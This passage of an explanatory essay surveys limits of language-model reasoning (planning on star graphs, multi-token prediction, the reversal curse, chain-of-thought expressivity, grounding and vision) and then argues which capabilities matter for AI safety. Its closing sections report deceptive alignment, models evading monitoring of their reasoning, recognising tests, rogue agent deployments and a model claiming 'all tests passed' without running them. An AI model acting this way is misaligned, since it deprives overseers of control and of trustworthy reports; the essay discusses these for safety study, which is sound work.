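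Frydenlund argues that these changes help by providing easier versions of the problem. A network can learn to trace one link back, then two, and build up to the full arm. Some of the successful methods left the shortcut available, so the network does not have to lose it first. The original experiment was unusual in giving the network only the hardest version and the same fixed set of examples throughout. When Frydenlund kept the original settings and varied only the position of the goal, three of 20 runs succeeded.

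Frydenlund concludes that the failure reveals little about planning in general. The results support this conclusion for small graphs, but every method stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Other researchers have found similar limits on more general graphs.

A network that wrote the path backwards before answering learned the task easily, but one that could list the points of the arm in any order first did not discover the backward order and succeeded only in some runs. A chain of thought can therefore overcome the obstacle, but the model still has to learn which steps to write, from examples or through RL.

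### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy is to change the objective slightly. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same position. With two outputs, the loss is

½ × [−log p₁(next token) − log p₂(the token after it)]

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks this way but used only the first output to generate text, so the networks still wrote one token at a time. On star graphs with two arms of five points, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Training to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

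They also tested trees that branch at every point, so every step is a real choice and the shortcut doesn't work. Models trained on next-token prediction did learn these, and improved with more data and larger networks, though multi-token training usually did better. The gap was largest on 3-SAT problems, where accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token training. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

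Huang and colleagues mathematically analysed the smallest case, a path with one point between the hub and the goal. From the hub, the token after next is the goal, which is in the prompt. Predicting that token with the second output therefore trains an early layer to attend to the goal, and a later layer can then learn to find the point that leads there. With next-token training, both layers have to learn their parts from a single signal.

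The benefits may extend to tasks with many right answers. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, compare these tasks to inventing a pun like "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before choosing to ask about shoes and spies. In their simplest task, the model has to produce new triplets from a hidden family tree, each listing two siblings and then their parent.

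The efficient method is to pick the parent first and then two of its children. A network trained on the next token can instead work out the parent from the siblings it has just seen, so it never learns to pick the parent in advance. It has to learn pair by pair which children go together, which takes about n times as much data if each parent has n children.

The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. For a model with two billion parameters, multi-token training raised this score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks, mainly because the model copied fewer training examples. Small transformers gained less or nothing, and the larger models' news summaries became only slightly more varied. Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as inefficient on these tasks, whereas it failed completely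 on star graphs.

In both cases the obstacle comes from the objective together with the order of the data, since writing the path backwards or the parent first removes it. Developers have already adopted part of the remedy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used a form of multi-token prediction. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports experiments in which predicting several tokens made networks noticeably worse at predicting the next one. Nobody has shown that a large current model fails at planning for this reason, but results on the open-ended tasks suggest that next-token training may need more data than necessary to learn planning.

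### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings, and asked about them in both directions:

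| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a fact began with the name, and the model was given the rest of the fact and asked for the name, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

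The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. Given a celebrity, it named a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This comparison is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on and it may have declined to discuss private people. Base models from Meta, which had not been trained to withhold such information, showed the same pattern.

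GPT-4 could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so it did not lack the logic. The failure comes from how training stores facts. A sentence that puts A before B trains the network to predict B from A, but not A from B.

Changing either the training objective or the training data improves accuracy on reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% of reversed questions right after fine-tuning, compared with 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and accuracy on reversed questions rose sharply. They argue that adding more ordinary text cannot solve the problem, because most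 facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures date from 2023 and don't represent current models' scores. Machine-written training text can state a fact in both orders, and a model with a long chain of thought can list candidates and check each one in the order it learned. But models that learn from left to right probably still struggle to recall obscure facts in reverse when those facts appeared in their training text in only one order. This weakness limits what a model can reason about from memory more than it limits the model's ability to reason.

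### How much can a network compute before it writes?

LeCun also objects in his slides that a language model performs a constant number of computing steps for each token. In complexity theory, a standard transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input. This class probably excludes tracking the order of five cups through a long series of rearrangements, and deciding whether you can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets.

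In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not the street problem |
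| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the order of the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can carry out any computation if it has no limit on its steps.

The proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step: the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state. The transformer finds its place on the tape by adding up all the movements so far, then retrieves the last symbol it wrote there.

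These results assume idealised transformers, and the claims about what a single pass cannot do also depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures. Models usually run into other limits before this theoretical one. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than about six numbers without written steps. A network could in principle do much of that addition in parallel, so both models were far from using everything a single pass allows.

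This limit comes from the architecture and applies to any current model that has a fixed number of layers and must answer immediately. A model can overcome it by writing out intermediate steps, if it has learned to write the right ones. Each token it writes requires another pass through the network. In the parity experiments, whether the model learned the right steps depended heavily on the share of worked examples in the training text.

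## What does text leave out, and do images or bodies supply it?

Writing out steps lets a language model compute more before it answers, but the steps can only draw on what the model learned in training. Critics have long argued that a system that has only read text must lack something essential, but they mean different things by this. It might lack knowledge of the physical world, such as how a wet rope behaves when someone pulls it. It might lack meaning, in the sense of a link between the word "rope" and actual ropes. Or it might lack some ability to reason that people gain from seeing and acting. A model could have one of these gaps without the others, and a camera or a robot body might close only some of them.

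### The octopus

The best-known argument is that text leaves out meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is about something outside language. They argue that a language model has nothing to learn this relation from, because it receives only form in training.

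In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

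The octopus does well at small talk, because a reply about someone's day only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus couldn't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and A may be happy with that reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails because a useful answer requires connecting words to real objects. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

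The bear example is less convincing now than it was in 2020. The octopus has read only one conversation between two people, so it lacks information as well as meaning, whereas a modern language model has been trained on survival guides and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and replied that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise an answer to each. But a network can answer new questions without having memorised the answers. Othello-GPT picked legal moves on boards that no game can reach, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered counterfactual questions about systems for which its training included no such questions.

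The part of the argument about connecting words to objects holds up better. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it could not tell which was which. Bender and Koller make the same point with a model that learns from English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two. The model could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data lack the link that the question requires, but that is the point they want to make.

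Bender and Koller also imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Real code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a function should return, and they accept that these give a learner a partial link between code and what it does. They also limit their argument to systems that learn only from form, which excludes most of the strong models of 2026. When developers use RL to reward a model for programs that pass their tests, the model gets the information about results that the Java example leaves out.

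### How far assertions go

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much meaning a learner could get from statements like those in unit tests. The learner can query, without limit, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more than any real text offers. It succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that shows, for every context, which ones are equal.

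The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first match. It stops at the same string for "2+6" and "5+3", so it can tell that they are equal.

The problem arises when values depend on context, as with a variable in a program or a pronoun in a sentence. Suppose a language contains a fixed number M that the learner does not know. One program prints whether n is less than M, and another always prints "True". The learner tries n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the programs agree every time. If M is infinite, they will always agree, but if M is 1,000,001, they will disagree from that number on. Even if the programs agree on every value the learner tries, M might be just above the largest.

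This proves that, for some languages, no learner can master the language from such statements, but it counts a learner as successful only if it never makes a mistake, however large the number. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find what it needs to know about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language, though they think a similar result is likely to hold there. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large models, leaves the question more open. Its chapter on understanding calls it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but gives no definitive reason to think they could not.

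### Connecting words to pictures

If a model trained on text lacks a link between words and things, adding one may take little training. In *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2026) connected vision models to language models that had been trained only on text. They left both kinds of model unchanged and trained a small connection between them on 563,000 captioned images, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The combined system correctly labeled 51% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, where guessing would score 0.1%. On a Chinese version of the task it scored 38.7%, compared with 1.4% for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Language models that were better at predicting text also worked better with images.

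These results suggest that text teaches a model something about how things resemble one another. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how far a language model and a vision model agree about these resemblances, using a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, it finds the 20 others that the vision model represents most similarly, and the 20 captions that the language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption. If five of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the picture scores 25%. A language model that has never seen an animal can still place "wolf" near "dog" and far from "teapot", much as a vision model does with photos. Matching a fairly small number of words and pictures may then be enough to line up the rest, as a few landmarks can line up two maps of the same city.

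So text alone leaves this gap, since someone still has to show the octopus a coconut. But the gap is easy to close for a model that has already learned from text how coconuts relate to palms, ropes and islands.

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning includes what a speaker intends to convey, though, and not only what words label. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this intention from the standing meaning of an expression. A photo of a coconut doesn't show what A wanted from B. Bender and Koller think children learn to work out people's intentions by interacting with someone who is attending to the same thing. They mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it. If they are right, conversation would be a better remedy than images for this part of the problem. Chatbots get a limited form of conversation when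 developers train them on people's judgements of their answers.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun objects to the data as well as to the objective. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, goes through his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. Over four years that comes to

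16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun estimated that all the text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. By this estimate, a small child has taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models.

Counting bytes makes text and vision look more alike than they are. A million bytes of text is a long novel, while the optic nerves carry a million bytes in half a second, most of it the same as in the half second before. LeCun agrees that video is redundant but thinks it is full of information about gravity, motion and how objects behave. The calculation also can't show that sight is necessary, because blind children grow up to reason as well as anyone. LeCun says they get the data through touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models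 as link to smarter AI*. That is reasonable, but the claim is then about having some physical sense, rather than any particular amount of vision.

LeCun has a better argument for why a method that works for text may not work for the physical world. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) notes that a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. In Paris, LeCun gave the example of a dropped bottle, which anyone can predict will fall and perhaps splash. Nobody can predict where each drop will land, and a network trained to predict every pixel produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

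LeCun wants networks to learn an abstract description of a scene that leaves out unpredictable details, and to predict how that description will change. He compares this with the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature without tracking the position of each molecule. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build such systems, and he says its video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. Zahavy has a similar concern and calls for models that can simulate physical situations.

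A written description of a scene leaves out much of its visual detail. In *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, alexiglad used more than 90 words to describe a photo of a boat between two wooded mountainsides, but did not capture the shade of each tree, the pattern of the ripples or the shape of the rocks. People also seldom write down what every reader already knows from handling things.

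It is less clear how much this matters for intelligence. LeCun points out that nobody has built a general household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. But driving and housework also require perception and fast control, so they are weak evidence about what a model can know from text. LeCun also doesn't extend the complaint to every kind of reasoning. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. When he says that we are "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text", he counts understanding the physical world as part of that intelligence.

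Text therefore seems to leave a gap in physical knowledge, and video is a plausible way to fill it. The case for a body is more speculative. AMI's video models learned what is physically impossible by watching, so their success supports training on video but doesn't show that acting in the world would help.

### Reasoning without sight or hearing

A common reply to arguments like LeCun's is that thought depends on the relations between things, and text contains plenty of those. The usual example is deafblind people, who can be as intelligent as anyone even though evolution had almost no chance to adapt the brain to life without sight and hearing. Human intelligence therefore can't depend on having all the senses.

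Critics of this reply point out that deafblind people still have touch, smell, taste, balance and a sense of where their limbs are. They can build a three-dimensional model of their surroundings and learn about cause and effect by moving things. They may also inherit brain structures for dealing with objects, causes and other agents, whereas a language model would have to learn to deal with these from scratch. Defenders answer that a learner can find correlations in a single stream of data, and that deafblind people reason so well that anyone who thinks richer senses are necessary needs strong evidence.

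Deafblind people show that reasoning does not require sight or hearing, but the critics are right that this does not prove text is enough. Helen Keller learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. The octopus lacks that kind of link between word and thing.

Text-only language models are a better test because they have no sense of touch and no evolved brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's competition results, for example, show that mathematical reasoning doesn't require senses. But the model was trained on vastly more text than a person could read, so senses or evolved structure may still make learning far more efficient.

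### Using reasoning from text on images

If visual reasoning were a separate ability, a model that learned to reason from text would have to learn again for pictures. Han and colleagues' main experiments suggest that much of the ability carries over. They pretrained language models on different mixtures of text, connected each one to a vision network, and then trained it on captioned images and on instructions, many of which included images. In the comparison below, every model had 3 billion parameters and read 30 billion tokens. Reasoning text means code, mathematics and science, and visual text describes objects, their properties and their positions. The scores are averages over 16 tests with questions about images:

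| Reasoning text | 5% visual text | 10% visual text | 15% visual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| 60% | 31.9% | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| 70% | 31.9% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| 85% | 31.2% | 31.6% | 31.8% |

When reasoning text made up 60% of the mixture, raising visual text above 15% slightly lowered the scores. When the researchers varied one kind of text at a time, adding reasoning text helped until it reached 75% of the mixture, while most of the benefit of visual text came from a small amount. The differences in the table are small and come from a single random seed, so the exact best mixture is uncertain.

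Across 105 such models, those that did well on science and mathematics questions about images also tended to do well on counting and spatial puzzles. Those that were good at recognising things in images tended to be good at reading text in them. These correlations were only moderate (0.33 and 0.37), but scores on the reasoning tasks had almost no correlation with scores on the perception tasks. Training on more reasoning text improved reasoning scores by similar amounts with three different vision networks. Perception scores depended more on the vision network, and fell most when the researchers removed perception examples from the final training.

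This is good evidence that models need images to learn to see, but need them much less to learn to reason about what they see. However, models can answer some questions about images from the wording of the question alone, and reasoning text may help partly by improving these guesses.

A model can also have the ability to reason and fail to use it on images. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as ordinary text and as pictures of typed text. Results on GSM8K, the school word problems, varied widely:

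| Model | Ordinary text | Picture of the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B largely stopped writing out its reasoning when a problem was shown as a picture, with answers averaging 32 characters, compared with 618 for text. It could read the pictures well enough, since it scored 94.8% when it first copied out the text and then solved the problem from its copy. Sun and colleagues then trained it on pictures of problems, paired with the solutions it had written for the text versions. This raised its score on pictures to 92.7% without changing the vision part of the network.

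The model already had the ability to solve the problems, but it had to learn to write out the steps when a problem came as a picture. Another model, Pixtral-12B, also wrote much shorter answers to pictures, but GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy on them, so the problem affects only some models. The experiment used pictures of words, so it did not test whether models can reason about scenes.

### Do images improve reasoning about text?

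Seeing might still make a model better at reasoning in general, but the gains measured so far are small. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published exam scores with and without vision. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam either way. With vision, its score rose from 157 to 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate admissions, and from 48 to 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics competition. On the AMC 10, for younger students, its score fell from 36 to 30. Some of the gains may come from seeing the diagrams in the questions rather than from better reasoning.

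alexiglad argues that adding images to language models has not improved their reasoning about text and has often made it worse, partly because they forget some of what they had learned from text. Gan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, agree that this is the usual result, but they found a way to get a modest benefit. They add a term to the training loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × (1 − S)

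Here S measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the language model's representations of a set of captions match a vision model's representations of the corresponding images, and λ sets the weight given to S. The language model receives no images in training or in the tests.

For a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, the method raised average accuracy on six tests by 1.2 percentage points. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned larger models, the best version raised Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K from 41.6% to 44.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 75.0% to 76.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell slightly. Matching the language model to an untrained vision network worked less well, which suggests that some of the benefit came from images. But Gan and colleagues tried three versions of the method and highlighted the best result for each test, which exaggerates the gains, and differences of a point or two could be chance.

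*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that images matter more for knowledge than for reasoning. Language models whose representations were closer to a vision model's did better on MMLU and ARC, which test knowledge as well as reasoning, but not significantly better on GSM8K. By contrast, Gan and colleagues found gains on GSM8K, although a comparison between existing models need not match the effect of changing how one model is trained.

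A lack of physical knowledge can also look like poor reasoning. One of Gan and colleagues' test questions asks how to push a child on a swing while sitting down. The ordinary model chose to tie a string to the bar at the top of the swing and pull, while the model matched to images chose to tie it to the handle or base. The ordinary model may have followed a sensible plan and been wrong only about which part of a swing moves. Text leaves gaps like this, which will cause mistakes about ropes and catapults even in a model that can solve olympiad problems.

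## Why do some argue that this reasoning is the capability to study for safety?

The abilities of AI systems are so uneven that safety researchers, who try to prevent these systems from causing serious harm, have to decide which ability to focus on. Some would put reasoning ahead of perception, image generation and control of a robot body. Another candidate is the pursuit of goals, which concerns what a system tends to do with its abilities. People give several independent arguments for putting reasoning first.

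### A general assistant can fail in many ways

Until about 2020, people who wanted to study alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts as people want it to, had to work with narrow systems or pure theory. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that language models had changed this. They wrote that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. The old excuse was that no general and highly capable AI existed to experiment on.

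They called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. People can ask a text assistant for almost anything, so it can fail in "myriad ways". It might give bad medical advice, imply that it can book a flight when it can't, or help someone build a bomb. A program that labels photographs can also do harm, for example by working badly on darker skin, but researchers can list most of its possible failures in advance.

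In one experiment that drew on this generality, they gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The assistant never refused a request or resisted manipulation in these conversations, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt helped larger models more, and it lowered their scores on a programming test only slightly, if at all.

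This is a good argument for studying language models, but a weaker one for studying their reasoning, since an assistant can also fail through ignorance or flattery. It also doesn't show that language models are more dangerous than other systems. They may just be easier to question and experiment on.

Askell and colleagues also worried that aligning extremely capable systems will be a different kind of problem from aligning the models of 2021. They thought the best preparation was to align current models first and then study what changes as models improve. This approach works if problems show up in weak models before they become dangerous in strong ones.

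### What set humans apart

Another argument compares humans with other animals. Many animals see, smell or move better than people do, and they have had these abilities for hundreds of millions of years without taking over the planet. Humans did so in a tiny fraction of that time, and language is an obvious difference between the two. On this view, a machine that is good with language is much more worrying than one with excellent vision, because it has the ability that put humans in charge of other species.

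But this happened only once, and humans differ from other animals in more than reasoning. They also have hands, live in large groups and spend many years learning from adults. A dolphin that reasoned as well as a person still could not have smelted iron. The example of deafblind people doesn't answer this objection, because they have hands too.

Language may also have mattered less for reasoning than for passing on discoveries, so that each generation could start where the last one stopped. A clever person who grew up alone would not invent much. But if accumulated knowledge was the main advantage, that offers little reassurance about language models, because they absorb much of it in pretraining and can leave written notes for one another. The comparison gives some reason to expect more from language than from vision, but it can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of the other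 things that language makes possible.

### Deception, long plans and recognising a test

Some of the behaviour that most worries safety researchers depends on reasoning. A model that deliberately deceives a supervisor has to work out what the supervisor can see and what they will conclude from it. Carrying out a long plan requires putting steps in order and revising them when something goes wrong. A model that recognises a test has to infer this from clues, such as a password left in an oddly convenient place. A model can do all of this using only text.

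Google DeepMind built this idea into its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company will respond. Version 2.0, from February 2025, included a section it called exploratory on deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. The section used two levels of instrumental reasoning, or working out which actions would serve a goal. A model at the first level could undermine human control if the company relied only on basic oversight, and one at the second level might do so even while an automated system monitored its reasoning. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it did not expect automated monitoring to be enough in the long term if models reached stronger levels of instrumental reasoning.

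The current version no longer has these two levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces them with a single "tracked capability level", a threshold below the ones for severe harm. It has two components:

- Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running.
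- Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

A model reaches the threshold when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough of both that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further precautions. The company then periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from using the model internally. It therefore still treats this danger as dependent on reasoning, although it has dropped the separate scale for measuring it.

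The threshold is also hard to apply. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold. The commentary also calls this arguably the most important new threshold to get right.

A more basic objection to the argument from dependence is that medicine, programming and AI safety research require reasoning just as deliberate deception does. A threshold based on reasoning will eventually include every strong model, so it will no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Some deception also needs very little reasoning. If training rewards a model for writing "all tests passed", it may learn to write this out of habit, whether or not it ran the tests.

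Google DeepMind's rules partly allow for this. When a model's reasoning ability reaches the threshold, the company has to look more closely, but it may still deploy the model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the "propensities" that serious harm would require.

### How far text and code reach

Recent work in cryptography is evidence that a model able to deceive people could also do a lot of harm just by writing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

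Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK could be attacked if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in its underlying mathematics, but they had not established whether anyone could. Several copies of the model read the published research, ran calculations and sent one another messages. One copy dismissed the main idea as infeasible, but another made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher supervising the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

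No working system was at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK, and attacks on its larger keys are still impractical. A second result, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, also put no working system at risk. The model made the best attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. The model found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

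AI research may be the more important case, because a system that speeds it up also makes every other ability arrive sooner. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

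These estimates are uncertain. Lorica explains that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the main conclusions.

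Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If growth in computing power has not sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

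rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, improving methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and improving them three times as fast takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

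The two figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the formula is only a simple assumption. If labour mattered less than computing power, the same doubling would require an even larger increase in labour. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 times, a much smaller increase would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

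Google DeepMind also treats AI research as the ability that needs the most protection. For each threshold in its framework, it recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights:

| What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Help people carry out cyberattacks that cause severe harm | 2+ |
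| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high (exploratory) | 2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

No row covers recognising images, generating them or moving a robot. This is evidence of what one leading developer thinks could cause severe harm, although the framework leaves less severe risks to other policies. The company says it included the last row because someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond those in the other rows.

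One weakness of the argument from reach is that cryptography and AI research are unusually easy to do with text and code. Someone still has to make and test a new material or drug that a model proposes. A model can also have large effects on research while posing little immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

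### Goals and dispositions

A chess program can plan many moves ahead, but nobody expects it to plan how to stop people from switching it off, because it has no goals outside the game. People who put goals first conclude that researchers should mainly study what a system is trying to do. In their view, strong reasoning is harmless unless the system has a harmful purpose, in which case even moderate reasoning can be dangerous.

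METR considers both ability and motive, and agents would need both to start a rogue deployment. It gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, which is a group of agents that keeps running without people knowing about it.

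If harm requires both capable reasoning and a harmful disposition, people can probably do more about the disposition. Companies are unlikely to give up better reasoning, because it is much of what they sell, but they have good reason to change a harmful disposition if they find one. This seems to me a strong practical case for working on dispositions, though reasoning is still worth measuring closely because it determines how much damage a bad disposition can do.

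The AES result shows how much disposition can matter even when nobody is worried about harm. In its first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find and stopped. The researcher then told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and after a few more encouraging messages it found the new attack. Its weights had not changed, so it presumably had the ability from the start but lacked the persistence to use it.

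### Learning on the job

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs that work like the human brain, thinks language models still lack the most dangerous capability. He thinks much of their competence comes from imitating what people have written. Someone who spends a year working on a new subject keeps learning and gains skills they didn't get from a textbook, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Byrnes expects the greater danger to come from systems that learn continually and pursue their own goals.

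If he is right, studying the reasoning of current models may be poor preparation for systems that keep learning, because those systems could change after their developers finish testing them. The main dispute is over how far written notes can replace this kind of learning. A model can record what it discovers and reread it later, which works well for facts and plans. It is less clear that notes can teach a model a skill that takes a person months of practice, or a way of thinking that nobody has described in text.

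### Physical harm

For some harms, abilities such as perception and movement matter more than reasoning. A driverless car that fails to see a pedestrian is dangerous even if it reasons well, and a surgical robot must move precisely. Image generators can produce convincing fake photographs of real people without planning. Anyone concerned mainly with road accidents or fake photographs should study those abilities directly.

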